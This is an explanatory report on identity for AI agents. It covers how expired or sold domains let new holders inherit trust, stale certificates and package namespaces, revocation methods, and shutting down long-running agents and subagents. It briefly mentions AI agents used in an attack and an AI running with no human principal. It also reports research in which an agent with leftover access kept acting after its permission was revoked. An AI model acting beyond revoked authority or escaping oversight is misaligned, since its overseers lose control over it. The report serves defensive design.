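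Criminals may choose not to register their agents. Hadfield and colleagues point out that the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were eventually traced to OpenAI, but that an attacker who hides their tracks, or an AI with no human principal on a poorly monitored server, would be harder to find. Neither would have a reason to register, so registration would stop them only where counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered agents. A bank can refuse because its customers already have to identify themselves. A public website would have more trouble because an unregistered agent can pretend to be a person, so the site would have to ask its human visitors to prove that they aren't agents.

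## What happens when a name expires and someone else takes it

The four designs differ on whether an agent's name may pass to somebody else. ANS builds on domain names, which often change hands, and is meant to detect when this happens. Key-based designs have no registrar that could resell a name, and a registry of people and companies can avoid reuse by never issuing the same number twice. The question mostly doesn't arise with workload identity, because its names are mainly for use inside one company.

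Letting domains change hands makes sense because people want short, readable names, and the supply would shrink every year if nobody could reuse abandoned ones. Infoblox, which sells DNS security products, found that in the first half of 2026 people re-registered about 50,400 expired domains a day under generic endings such as .com (not country endings such as .de). That was nearly a fifth of all new registrations under those endings. The count leaves out domains that changed hands before the registry deleted them, so the real number is higher.

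### How a domain expires

A company that forgets to renew a .com domain normally has more than two months to get it back. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual sequence after expiry, which takes about 80 days.

| Stage | Usual length | What the old holder can do | Does the domain work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal grace | Up to 45 days | Renew, sometimes for an extra fee | Sometimes |
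| Redemption | 30 days | Recover the domain for a higher fee | No |
| Pending delete | 5 days | Nothing | No |

After that, anyone can register the name.

ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* sets the minimum rules for generic endings. The registrar must remind the holder about a month before expiry and again about a week before. If the holder hasn't renewed, the registrar must send at least one more notice within five days after expiry. Before deleting a domain, the registrar must also interrupt the domain's normal service, usually for at least the last eight days in which the holder can renew. This serves as a last warning, because somebody will probably notice when the website and email stop working.

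The reminders often go to an email address at the expiring domain, which stops receiving mail once the interruption begins. ICANN therefore suggests adding a second contact address at a different domain.

The 80 days are customary but not guaranteed. A registrar may delete a domain as soon as it expires, which leaves the holder only the 30-day redemption period. Countries set the rules for their own domain endings, and according to GoDaddy's *Domains core concepts*, some allow no grace period.

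A registrar can also sell an expired domain before deleting it. ICANN's *5 Things every Domain Name Registrant should know* warns holders that their registrar may auction the name during the grace period if its terms of service allow this. In 2017, GoDaddy put expired domains up for auction from the 26th day after expiry. The old holder could still cancel the sale by renewing. Otherwise, the winning bidder took over the existing registration, and the registrar and the auction platform kept the money.

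An expired domain sold at auction before the registry deletes it keeps its original creation date, while a buyer who waits for the deletion gets a new date. A new date is one of the few public signs that a domain has a new owner, and many security tools are more suspicious of new domains than of old ones. Someone who buys a domain at auction in 2027 could therefore hold one that appears to have had the same owner since 2009.

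Valuable names rarely stay free for long. Specialist companies flood the registry with registration requests at the moment a name is deleted, a practice called drop-catching. Lauinger and colleagues found that buyers re-registered about 10% of deleted .com domains on the day they were deleted. Most of the new sites showed only advertisements, so the typical buyer is a speculator rather than a fraudster.

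### Links that outlive the owner

When a domain expires, other systems may still treat it as valid. Certificates, payment addresses and software accounts can all become stale links, which either still tie the name to its former holder or give a new holder what the former one built up.

Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*, measured how common stale links are in three systems that rely on domains:

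- Web certificates.
- The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which can tie a domain to a cryptocurrency wallet. In its older method, ENS checks the domain once and writes the link to a blockchain. In its newer method, it checks a DNS record every time somebody uses the name.
- Maven Central, a public repository of Java software. Whoever proves control of example.com can publish packages under the prefix com.example, much as in the MCP registry.

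No public source gives a domain's full ownership history, so the researchers reconstructed it from current registration records, daily lists of active domains under 1,291 endings, and their own daily DNS queries. If a domain disappeared for 80 days or more, they generally assumed that its registration had ended. They then matched each link to the registration that was active when the link was created. If that registration had ended but the link was still valid, they counted the link as stale.

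| System | When it checks the domain | Share of links that are stale | How long stale links last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates for new domains | When a CA issues the certificate | About 2.7% | Until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it (median 75 days) |
| ENS, older method | Once | About 24% | Until a new holder replaces them, which none has done |
| Maven Central | Once | 15.2% | Permanently |
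| ENS, newer method | At every use | None | Not applicable |

The certificate figure comes from 52.2 million certificates collected over about six months, and the Maven figure from 31,853 namespaces (Maven's term for its prefixes). The ENS sample is much smaller, at 1,882 links. The paper gives the number of stale links as 423, 425 and 456 in different places, so the true share could be closer to 22%.

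A certificate has an expiry date, which limits the damage a stale one can do. ENS's older method has no expiry date and no way to prove that a DNS record has disappeared. The median stale link is 1.9 years old under that method and 3.5 years old in Maven Central.

In ENS and Maven Central, most links went stale shortly after an anniversary of the domain's registration, which suggests that the holders didn't renew. By contrast, about 40% of the stale certificates belonged to domains that lasted five days or less, the period in which a registrar can cancel a new registration cheaply. Some people may register domains in bulk, obtain certificates and drop the domains at once, but registrars and registries also shut down abusive domains during those days.

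Links created soon after the domain was registered were also more likely to go stale. In ENS, the median time between registering the domain and creating the link was four days for links that later went stale and 292 days for the others. This is a reason to worry about registering a new domain for each agent project. An agent under the company's main domain is probably safer, because the company will notice if the domain expires and its website and email stop working.

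### When the old and new holders overlap

A stale link does the most harm when someone else has taken the name. Of 675,000 stale certificates, about 33,000 were still valid after a new registration of the domain began. Servers kept presenting 7,300 of these for a median of 49 days after the new registration began. The operator of such a server could have impersonated the domain's new holder, but only after diverting the domain's visitors to that server.

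In Maven Central, 547 namespaces published new software versions after their domains had lapsed. Someone had since re-registered the domains of 290 of these namespaces, 214 of which published new versions after the re-registration. Programs that automatically download the latest version could therefore be running code from a stranger.

Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, said in 2024 that it had disabled accounts tied to expired domains. It also manually reviews any attempt to claim an existing namespace. The researchers found activity in stale namespaces as recently as 2026 and doubt that disabling the accounts is enough.

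None of this proves that an attack happened. A developer who forgot to renew a domain, kept publishing and later registered it again would look the same in these data as a criminal who bought the expired domain. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the packages' contents and signing keys, which Thottungal Valapu and colleagues have not yet done.

The percentages could be too high or too low. The certificate sample covers only newly registered domains, which tend to be short-lived, so 2.7% is probably too high for the web as a whole. But the method can't detect a sale or auction that leaves the registration in place, and it can miss a domain that someone re-registered immediately after deletion. The researchers are trying to obtain the actual registration history of a major domain ending to check their reconstruction.

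Miramirkhani, Barron and colleagues (2018) observed that some expired domains are valuable because of their wording and others because people and software still trust them (residual trust). Thottungal Valapu and colleagues report that *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that changes in web infrastructure can leave outside parties with working keys for domains they no longer control. For example, if a supplier moves its invoicing agent to another hosting firm, the old firm might keep a valid certificate and key for the supplier's domain, even though the supplier never lost the domain.

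### What new holders have inherited

Someone who buys an expired domain can gain access to accounts tied to its old email addresses. *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw* describes how Ayrey bought a failed startup's domain and recreated its former employees' email addresses. Ayrey couldn't read their old emails but could use "Sign in with Google" to enter their accounts at ChatGPT, Slack, Notion, Zoom and several HR services, some of which held social security numbers.

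This worked because Google sends a service the user's email address and the company's domain, and both were the same as before. Ayrey found more than 100,000 domains of failed startups for sale and estimated that they could give access to more than ten million accounts. The estimate is rough because it assumes ten employees per startup and ten services per employee.

Google also sends each service a user number that is supposed to stay the same. But an engineer at a large technology company told Ayrey that the number changed in about 0.04% of logins, affecting hundreds of its users in a week. Ayrey asked Google to add two permanent numbers, one for the user and one for the company's workspace. Google at first declined to fix the problem, then reopened the case in December 2024 and said it was working on a fix. Computing's *Vulnerability in Google’s OAuth System exposes millions to risk* reported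 that Google said strong protection was already in place.

A new holder can also gain the ability to publish software from the previous holder's account. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, lets users reset a forgotten password by email. If a developer's email domain expires, an attacker can buy it, set up a mail server and request a reset. In 2022, somebody bought the email domain of the developer of a package called ctx and used the package to spread malware, according to TechRadar's *PyPl is blocking hundreds of expired domains to halt malware attacks*.

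PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how the repository now monitors the status of its users' email domains. When a domain enters redemption, PyPI stops treating addresses there as verified and won't send password resets to them. It had done this to more than 1,800 addresses by August 2025. The check is sensible and takes little effort, but a registrar can auction a domain before redemption begins, and PyPI would presumably miss that.

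Sometimes the new holder of a domain inherits only its visitors. Infoblox describes a marketing startup whose domain expired after a larger company bought the business. Major news sites had built links to that domain into their pages, and nobody removed them, though they returned nothing for years. In February 2026, an attacker registered the domain and began sending the news sites' visitors to malware.

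### A lapsed agent domain, day by day

The same thing could happen to the supplier in the wire-transfer case. Suppose its domain, supplier.example, follows the rules for .com, and its invoicing agent has an ANS registration valid from 5 January to 5 August 2027. The supplier has started using a new brand name, and the employee who looked after the old domain has left.

1. On 30 January and 22 February, the registrar sends reminders to the former employee's address. Nobody reads them.
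2. On 1 March, the registration expires. The invoicing agent keeps working, so nobody notices.
3. On 7 April, the registrar interrupts the domain and the agent goes offline. The payer's software records an outage.
4. On 15 April, the registrar deletes the registration. The public record now shows that the domain is in redemption.
5. On 15 May, the supplier loses its last chance to recover the domain.
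6. On 20 May, the registry releases the name, and a drop-catching service registers it for a fraudster.
7. On 21 May, the fraudster sets up an agent at invoices.supplier.example and gets an ordinary certificate for it. The agent sends the payer an invoice for $50,000 with new bank details.

An expired domain that someone else has registered is worse than a look-alike domain, because the payer has used that exact address for years. If the payment agent checks only the address and the certificate, both will pass.

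An auction would leave fewer clues. The registrar could list the domain on 27 March and transfer it to the fraudster on 13 April, with its original creation date. ICANN wrote the rule on interruptions for domains that a registrar deletes, so a domain sold at auction might never go offline. The fraudster could also copy the old DNS records, which are public, and leave them unchanged until the fake agent was ready.

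### Whether ANS would notice

The fraudster could get past all three checks for a change of control in the April draft by Courtney and colleagues.

If the supplier's agent doesn't change version, the registration authority won't repeat its domain check until the renewal in August. A check between 7 April and 20 May would have failed because the domain was offline, and repeated failures would have led the authority to revoke the registration. But after 20 May, the fraudster would pass the check, because it shows only who controls the domain now, not whether control has changed. A weekly check would largely fix this problem, at least for domains that go offline before they change hands.

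The draft's monitor relies on the public record of who registered the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues considered this method for their own research but rejected it as impractical. Registries and registrars have removed most names from public records since the EU's privacy law took effect, and many holders use privacy services that hide the rest. GoDaddy, where the draft's lead author works, turns on such a service by default for every registration. The record could therefore show the same placeholder before and after the sale. The monitor would work better if it checked the creation date and redemption status, which generic registries still publish, but the draft mentions only the registrant.

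The most useful check is for a provider conflict. A payer that uses the Gold checks would notice that the fraudster's certificate doesn't match the one in the log, so the fraudster has to register the fake agent. The authority would then see a different provider ID on a domain that already has an active agent. The draft requires the authority to revoke the genuine supplier's earlier registration. This fits the design, because the supplier no longer holds the domain, but it leaves the fraudster with the only active registration. A payer that checks only for a valid registration would still send the money.

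The conflict check applies only while the old registration is active, so a fraudster could wait until that registration expired in August. Provider IDs also have meaning only within one registration authority, so a fraudster might avoid the conflict by registering with another authority.

The draft doesn't require trust indexes to discard a domain's old reputation when a conflict occurs. A careful index could do so, because the log records both provider IDs and the date of the change. The payer could also store the supplier's provider ID or LEI and stop any payment if it changes. Either measure would have prevented the loss in this example, but both require someone to check the details in the log, not just a yes-or-no result.

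### A sale is harder to detect than a lapse

When a domain lapses, the old holder doesn't help the new one. The agent usually goes offline for a while, and the new holder lacks its private keys and software. In a sale, the seller can hand over the keys and software without interrupting the service.

A sale can be as dangerous as an expired domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues mention an attacker who bought a company that made WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites) and then released new versions with a hidden way in. The plugins had more than 20,000 active installations. No domain had to lapse, and users had no obvious reason to distrust the updates.

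PyPI deliberately ignores transfers of unexpired domains because it assumes both parties have agreed to them. This policy is reasonable for password resets, since a seller can be expected to move its accounts first, but less so for agents, because the people who need protection are the agent's customers, who aren't parties to the sale.

Even the registry may not know about a sale, because under many generic endings only the registrar holds the registrant's details. ICANN's *Report of the Technical Study Group* (2026), a draft on linking domains to other naming systems, notes that a registrar can record a new registrant without the registry finding out. GoDaddy asks the previous registrant to approve certain changes to the name or email address on a registration, but only if privacy protection is off, and a seller would approve the change anyway.

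If somebody buys the whole supplier instead of its domain, the registrant and the LEI stay the same. Identity schemes based on companies don't usually treat a change of owners as a new identity. The payer would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce a change of ownership, as many ordinary contracts do.

### What each remedy would cost

Five remedies could make reassignment safer. They differ in whether they protect against the old holder or the new one, since either can misuse a stale link.

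| Remedy | Does it stop the old holder from using the name? | Does it stop a new holder from inheriting trust after a lapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Retire the name permanently | No | Yes |
| Quarantine the name for a period | Yes, if the period outlasts the old credentials | Only where the trust fades in that time |
| Give each holder a new number | Yes, if verifiers check the number | Yes, if verifiers check the number |
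| Reset the name's reputation | No | Yes, if somebody detects the change |
| Check the domain at every use | Yes | No |

None of them reveals a sale that both parties hide.

Permanently retiring keys and numbers loses almost nothing, because the supply is practically unlimited. Permanently retiring expired domains would be a large loss. At Infoblox's rate, people re-register more than 18 million of them a year under generic endings. A company can still retire names within its own domain. If one agent has used the name invoices.supplier.example, the supplier can give the next agent a different name. This protects customers only for as long as the supplier keeps the domain.

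A quarantine is a compromise, and the redemption period already acts as a short quarantine. A longer one would let more certificates expire before the name changed hands, but it would do little about user accounts or links in web pages, as the news sites' experience shows. Honest buyers would also wait longer, and registries would lose fees. ICANN's study group describes a variant for registries that also run a second naming system. If a domain expires but its holder still uses the matching name in the other system, the registry would not let anyone else register the domain.

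Each domain would have a public holder number that changes whenever the domain gets a new holder but doesn't reveal who the holder is. The payer would store the name and number together and stop the payment if the number changed. The study group suggests something similar, in which a registry would receive just enough information to tell whether a domain still has the same holder. Registrars would have to report every change of holder, and each service that relies on domains would have to store the number. Ayrey's proposal to Google follows the same idea.

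False alarms are the main risk. If a holder number changed by mistake as often as Google's user number reportedly did, a company that checked 10,000 agents a day would wrongly stop about four payments a day. That error rate is acceptable for $50,000 payments if a person reviews each one that is stopped, but it would be a nuisance for a service that handles millions of small payments.

Resetting a name's reputation when it changes hands is fair if a fraudster has bought a lapsed domain, but unfair if a company has bought a competitor and kept its staff, software and customers. A reset also gives buyers a reason to hide a purchase. A trust index could instead show each holder's record separately and let the payer decide how much the earlier record should count.

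Thottungal Valapu and colleagues most strongly recommend checking a domain at every use. Their finding of zero stale links for ENS's newer method is impressive, but it means only that the link always follows the current holder. If a fraudster buys the domain and points it to a different wallet, ENS will work as designed and send payments to the fraudster. Checking at every use therefore protects a new holder from the old one, but it doesn't protect the payer in the wire case, who is at risk from the new holder.

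Sheth, Kaizer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integration of DNS Domain Names into Application Environments* that services which check domains too often may run into rate limits, especially when many domains share the same servers. Services also have to decide what to do during a temporary outage or after an attacker has briefly hijacked a domain. Sheth and colleagues, who work at Verisign, Bluesky and ENS Labs, advise services to plan for expiry and document how they will respond, but their draft doesn't require any particular method. The IETF's working group on DNS operations had reached consensus on the draft by late October 2026, but the IETF had not yet published it as a final document.

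Where constant checks are impractical, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues recommend expiry dates. They also suggest protecting whatever the name leads to with a separate key, which would help the payer more than the other measures. In ENS, someone who buys a domain can redirect future payments but can't take the money already in the old wallet, because that requires the wallet's own key. An agent's reputation could be protected similarly, so that a new holder of the domain couldn't claim the old record without the old holder's key.

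Bluesky already separates the two, since other records refer to an account by its DID rather than its domain name. If the payer had stored the supplier's DID or LEI when they signed their contract, the identifier of the fraudster of 21 May would not have matched it, even though the address was right. This is probably the best arrangement for companies that already know each other. It doesn't help a new customer who finds the supplier's old domain through a search and has no earlier identifier to compare.

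For those strangers, the choice between a holder number, a reputation reset and a quarantine depends on how agent domains usually change hands, which nobody has measured yet. If most change hands by lapsing, frequent checks of the creation date and redemption status would catch many of these changes with little effort. If registrar auctions and private sales are more common, only a holder number or a credential for the company behind the agent would help. A registry could find out by assigning holder numbers under one domain ending for a year, then counting the changes of holder ordinary monitoring missed and the false alarms the numbers caused.

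## Revoking a credential or letting it expire

A supplier can keep its domain and still lose control of its agent's identity. A thief who copies the invoicing agent's private key can sign invoices as that agent for as long as verifiers accept the matching credential. The supplier can ask the issuer to revoke the credential, but this helps only if verifiers learn of the revocation. Or it can use short-lived credentials, so that a stolen one soon expires without being revoked.

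Agent designers disagree about whether to rely on revocation or expiry. Credentials last minutes under workload identity but up to 365 days under Sharif's simpler certificate profile, and the ANS draft sets no maximum for its identity certificates. The longer a credential lasts, the more its safety depends on revocation, which has a poor record on the web.

### How verifiers learn about a revocation

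The traditional method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file in which a CA publishes the serial number of each certificate it has revoked, with the time and sometimes the reason. Browsers download the file and keep a copy. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* notes that browsers typically fetched a new copy only every few hours or days, so they could go on accepting a revoked certificate until the next download.

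With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser asks the CA's server about one certificate at a time. The server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) explains. The browser doesn't need to store a list of revoked certificates, but the CA can see which sites people visit. If agents used OCSP, a CA could work out which companies do business with each other.

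If the OCSP server doesn't answer, most browsers skip the check and connect anyway, a policy called soft-fail. This provides very little protection against a capable attacker. To impersonate a website with a stolen key, an attacker usually has to divert the visitor's traffic, and someone who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* attributes this objection to the security engineer Adam Langley.

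Soft-fail would work somewhat better in the wire case. A thief with the invoicing agent's key could contact the payer directly without controlling the payer's connection to the CA, and so might not be able to block the revocation check. But the thief could still wait for an outage at the CA, or cause one by flooding its server with traffic.

The payer could instead refuse to deal with an agent until the CA answers, which is called hard-fail. Every outage at the CA would then stop honest agents too. Running a separate status server wouldn't remove this problem. *Fine-grained CDN Delegation* (2025), a proposal for website owners who lend their identity to delivery networks, points out that an owner's own server would get less traffic but still need to be available almost all the time.

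In a variant called stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and sends it with its certificate. The CA no longer learns who visits the site, and the browser makes one fewer query. But a thief can leave the answer out, and the browser will fall back to soft-fail. An option called Must-Staple closed this gap by making browsers reject the certificate if the answer was missing, but very few of Let's Encrypt's customers used it.

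Let's Encrypt has since abandoned OCSP and now publishes only CRLs. It followed the timetable in its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, removing OCSP addresses from new certificates on 7 May and shutting down the servers on 6 August.

Browsers have also found better ways to use the lists. Chrome collects the most important revocations from many CRLs and sends them to users with its own updates. CRLite compresses revocation data from the whole web into a small file called a filter. A simple filter is a long row of bits with a few positions marked for each revoked certificate. The browser calculates the positions for the certificate it is checking and sees whether they are all marked. A valid certificate can match by chance, so CRLite adds layers to correct these errors. *Atlas* (2026) uses the same approach for connected devices from different manufacturers.

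A local check suits agents because nobody can block it at the moment of payment and the CA doesn't learn about the deal. An attacker can still block the updates, so the maximum age that Reece wants for revocation data matters here too. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a simpler list for mobile networks. Each certificate's serial number is its position in a log, and the list contains ranges of revoked positions, so one entry can cover thousands of consecutive certificates. A similar list might work for ANS, which already records registrations in a log.

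### What happened when certificates had to go

In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software. It let attackers copy up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory at a time without leaving a trace, and that memory could include private keys. Up to 17% of secure web servers may have been vulnerable. Owners of vulnerable servers needed to fix the software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old certificate.

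Zhang and colleagues tracked certificates for the million most popular domains. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Owners who replaced a certificate left the old one valid 60% of the time, so a thief with the old key could keep using it. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends. CAs had updated more than 95% of the revocation lists within the previous day, so out-of-date lists were not the main obstacle.

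Owners could take their time after Heartbleed, but a CA that has issued certificates improperly must revoke them within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. Let's Encrypt faced the five-day deadline in 2020 because of a bug that affected about three million certificates. Before issuing a certificate, a CA must check whether the domain's DNS records allow it to. Let's Encrypt had not always repeated this check for every domain on a certificate.

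Let's Encrypt thought the danger was very small and asked for an exemption from the revocation deadline. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, replied that it doesn't grant exemptions and that a CA must weigh the harm of missing the deadline. According to *Let's Encrypt: Incomplete revocation for CAA rechecking bug* (jaas, 2020), the incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, the CA revoked 56% of the certificates in time. It left another 1.3 million in place, most of them still in use. It argued that if revocation broke so many sites, people would look up how to turn off revocation checks and never turn them back on. The last of the certificates expired or became invalid almost three months later.

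DigiCert, another large CA, had even less time to revoke certificates in 2024. Some of its domain checks had left out an underscore in front of a random value. DigiCert (2024) traced the omission to a redesign that began in August 2019. Its engineers fixed the fault in June 2024 without knowing it existed. There was a negligible chance that the omission had mattered for any particular certificate, but the rules still required DigiCert to revoke the affected ones within 24 hours.

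Many customers couldn't replace their certificates by the deadline. Some thought DigiCert's warning was a phishing email, and most had no automatic way to replace a certificate. After hearing about risks to critical infrastructure, DigiCert extended the deadline and revoked all 83,267 web certificates in five days, as *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (jeremy.rowley, 2024) records. One critic replied on the bug tracker that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. That would have met the deadline but taken the critical services offline without warning.

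After its own incident, Let's Encrypt developed ACME Renewal Information (ARI), a protocol that lets a CA's server instruct a customer's software to renew a certificate early. ARI could make mass revocation much less disruptive for agents, since software already manages their credentials. DigiCert had not yet adopted ARI when it had its own incident, and some of its customers couldn't replace their certificates within a day even with automated systems.

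### How long a stolen key stays useful

CAs and browser makers have responded by shortening certificates. The maximum lifetime of a public web certificate fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027. *Blink and you'll miss them 6 day certificates are here* (Helme, 2026) notes that it will be 47 days by 2029. Let's Encrypt has gone further with an optional certificate that lasts 160 hours, just over six days. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) gives unreliable revocation as one reason to offer it. The 24-hour revocation rule exempts short-lived certificates, so an error like DigiCert's would not force their owners to replace them urgently.

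A simple formula gives the length of time for which a thief can use a stolen key:

W = min(E, D + R)

When a credential is stolen, E is the time left until it expires, D is the time until somebody detects the theft, and R is the time the revocation then takes to reach verifiers. The thief can use the credential for a time W, which is the shorter of E and D + R.

Suppose a thief copies the invoicing agent's key just after the supplier receives the credential, so E equals the credential's full lifetime. DigiCert said on its status page in 2024 that revocations would appear in its lists and OCSP responses within four hours, so four hours is a reasonable value for R if the payer checks a fresh list.

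| Lifetime | Supplier notices after a day | Supplier notices after three weeks | Nobody notices, or the payer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 28 hours | 21 days and 4 hours | 200 days |
| 47 days | 28 hours | 21 days and 4 hours | 47 days |
| 160 hours | 28 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

If revocation works, a supplier that notices the theft within a day is no worse off with a 200-day certificate than with a six-day one. The short certificate helps when detection is slow or verifiers don't check for revocation. If the theft happened at a random moment, half the certificate's lifetime would remain on average, which would halve the figures in the last column.

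Revocation can also end a thief's access sooner than a very short lifetime would. If software detected a theft in five minutes and notified every verifier within ten seconds, the thief would lose access well before an hour-long credential expired. An agent can send many invoices in an hour, so a company that can detect misuse this quickly has reason to use both revocation and short lifetimes.

The formula holds only if the thief can't renew the credential. If the supplier gets a new certificate for the same key, the stolen key works with that one too, and the window starts again. The same happens if the thief still controls the server that requests new certificates.

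A former hosting company poses a similar risk, even though the supplier knows exactly when it left that company. In *Managed TLS Under Migration*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) moved test domains away from four hosting and delivery platforms. All four kept presenting the old certificate until it expired, and none revoked it. When nobody revokes a certificate, W equals E. Such platforms create and keep the private key, so the domain's owner usually has no direct way to revoke the certificate. This fits the finding by Thottungal Valapu and colleagues that only 4.3% of stale certificates had been revoked.

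### Subagents and work already under way

A web certificate serves one purpose, but an agent's permission can extend to subagents, other companies' tools and actions scheduled for later. Suppose the payer's procurement agent has asked the bank to send $50,000 at 5 p.m. At 3 p.m., the company discovers that somebody has tampered with the agent. It revokes the agent's token, cancels the task and confirms that the program has stopped. The bank still sends the money at 5 p.m. because it checked the token only when it accepted the order.

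*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) analyses cases like this. A cancel command in MCP or A2A is a request to stop, and doesn't guarantee that the other side has stopped. Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of authority. To shut an agent down, the company retires the current number so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could act on the old permissions also installs a "fence", a check at the moment of action. In their tests, a scheduled action still went through in both runs that only cancelled the task and in the run that only stopped new permissions. It failed in the two runs that also used a fence.

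Revoking too much also causes harm. The procurement agent might share a currency-conversion subagent with the sales department. If the company shuts down everything the procurement agent has used, it interrupts legitimate sales work. If it leaves the subagent alone, the subagent might keep acting on the procurement agent's authority. Zhu and Wang would let the subagent continue only after an explicit switch to permissions from the sales department alone.

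Zhu and Wang's method works only if all the services involved cooperate. If a service offers no way to check or block pending work, the result is "indeterminate", and they rightly don't count a timeout as success.

Other designs try to limit the problem in advance. Under *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a subagent's permission can't outlast its parent's or cover more actions. A scheme described in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) requires the parent agent to signal regularly that it is still running. When the signals stop, the credentials of all its descendants soon lapse, leaving only a short "zombie window" when they could still act. This helps after a theft, but during a network fault the same rule could stop hundreds of healthy subagents.

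Neither revoking a credential nor letting it expire can undo what an agent has already done. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revocation can't recall information that somebody has already received. A replacement agent can even make things worse by repeating an order that went through but whose confirmation never arrived. The paper recommends giving each operation a number that stays the same across attempts, so that the seller can recognise a duplicate.

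### Delivered is not the same as enforced

In the formula, R ends when the last verifier stops accepting the credential. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, show how easily a company could think this has happened too early. They studied tool gateways, which are programs that check an agent's permission before they pass its request to a tool. They divide revocation into six stages:

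1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiving server acknowledges the message.
4. The server verifies the message and saves it.
5. Every gateway blocks the permission and sends back a receipt.
6. None of the forbidden actions takes effect during a set period afterwards.

In their main experiment, two receiving servers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers cut the link between one server and its gateways, then replayed 225 requests under a revoked permission. The server had acknowledged and saved the revocation, so the issuer would have seen nothing wrong. Yet 112 of the 225 requests took effect. This happened in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. The share reflects how the researchers divided the requests among the gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such failures occur in practice.

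They also tested a live AI agent on ten file and database tasks. With revocation working normally, the agent made 31 further requests, and the gateways blocked them all. With the link cut, it made 344, of which 145 changed something. An agent that still has access keeps working and gives no sign that its permission should have ended.

Liu and colleagues also simulated ten ways to distribute revocations while an attacker suppressed a fifth of the traffic. When gateways checked every request and refused it if the check failed (hard-fail), honest agents lost 20% of their access. Allowing the request instead (soft-fail) avoided that loss but gave no evidence that the revocation had arrived. Credentials that expired after 60 seconds gave no such evidence either. Direct messages combined with a readable log and repairs between neighbouring gateways worked best, letting through fewer than one outdated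 request per gateway. Gateways that regularly read the log but made no repairs let about 50 through. When the attacker suppressed half the traffic, the repairs used more resources than the study allowed. The simulations didn't test real products, but they suggest that an issuer should ask for receipts from the gateways before it declares a revocation complete.

### Signatures made before the revocation

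After the supplier revokes a stolen key, the payer still has months of genuine invoices signed with it. Invalidating every old signature would leave the payer without evidence of past deals, but accepting any signature dated before the revocation would let the thief backdate new invoices.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent contacts should sign a receipt of what the agent did, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. If someone later steals the service's key, whether a receipt counts depends on when the log recorded it, not on the date written in it, because a thief can write any date in a receipt but can't backdate a log entry.

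The same rule could apply to invoices. Suppose a thief steals the supplier's key on 10 May and the supplier revokes it at noon on 12 May.

| Invoice | Date on the invoice | Time in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3 May | 3 May | Valid |
| Forged after the revocation | 3 May | 13 May | Rejected |
| Forged before the revocation | 11 May | 11 May | Valid |
| Genuine but logged late | 12 May, 11 a.m. | 12 May, 1 p.m. | Rejected |

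The forgery of 11 May gets through because nobody has noticed the theft yet. The supplier could move the official revocation time back to 10 May, but that would also cancel its genuine invoices from those two days. A dishonest company could backdate a revocation to escape an order it regretted, by claiming that a thief had its key at the time. The log's operator should record when a company makes such a claim, and a payer or court should be able to dispute a backdated revocation.

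The log also adds delay to R, since Figuera lets owners keep their copy of the key registry for 24 hours. Each receipt takes only about half a millisecond of computing time. Adoption is a bigger obstacle. Figuera acknowledges that no services issue these receipts yet and that they have little reason to start.

### Who may revoke

The owner of a stolen key needs to be able to revoke it, and should not have to give a reason. An issuer also needs to be able to revoke credentials that it issued by mistake. Inside one company, administrators and the platform can revoke credentials immediately. *Agent Authenticator* proposes destroying an agent's keys automatically if the company's login system ends the agent's session or the agent's hardware fails a check. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists many more triggers, including a change of model, tampering with the agent's memory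 and unusual patterns of requests.

These powers are weaker when agents from different companies deal with each other, as Reid and colleagues found for controls in general. The payer can't revoke the supplier's credential, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to reject it. Rejecting the credential protects the payer just as well as revoking it would, but doesn't protect anyone else.

Courts can also delay a revocation. In 2024, DigiCert's customer Alegeus, which runs online accounts for employees' health benefits, obtained a temporary court order against the revocation about 20 hours after DigiCert's warning. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that the order allowed a delay of up to seven days. The two companies soon settled, and DigiCert revoked Alegeus's certificates along with all the others.

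CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to CAs and browser makers, calls such orders an "existential threat". Alegeus had argued that millions of people could lose access to their accounts because of DigiCert's error, and that a week's delay would do no harm. The presentation replies that the industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation, and that the court had not seen the whole contract. It suggests that CAs oppose these orders in court, and that the industry might publish the names of customers who seek them.

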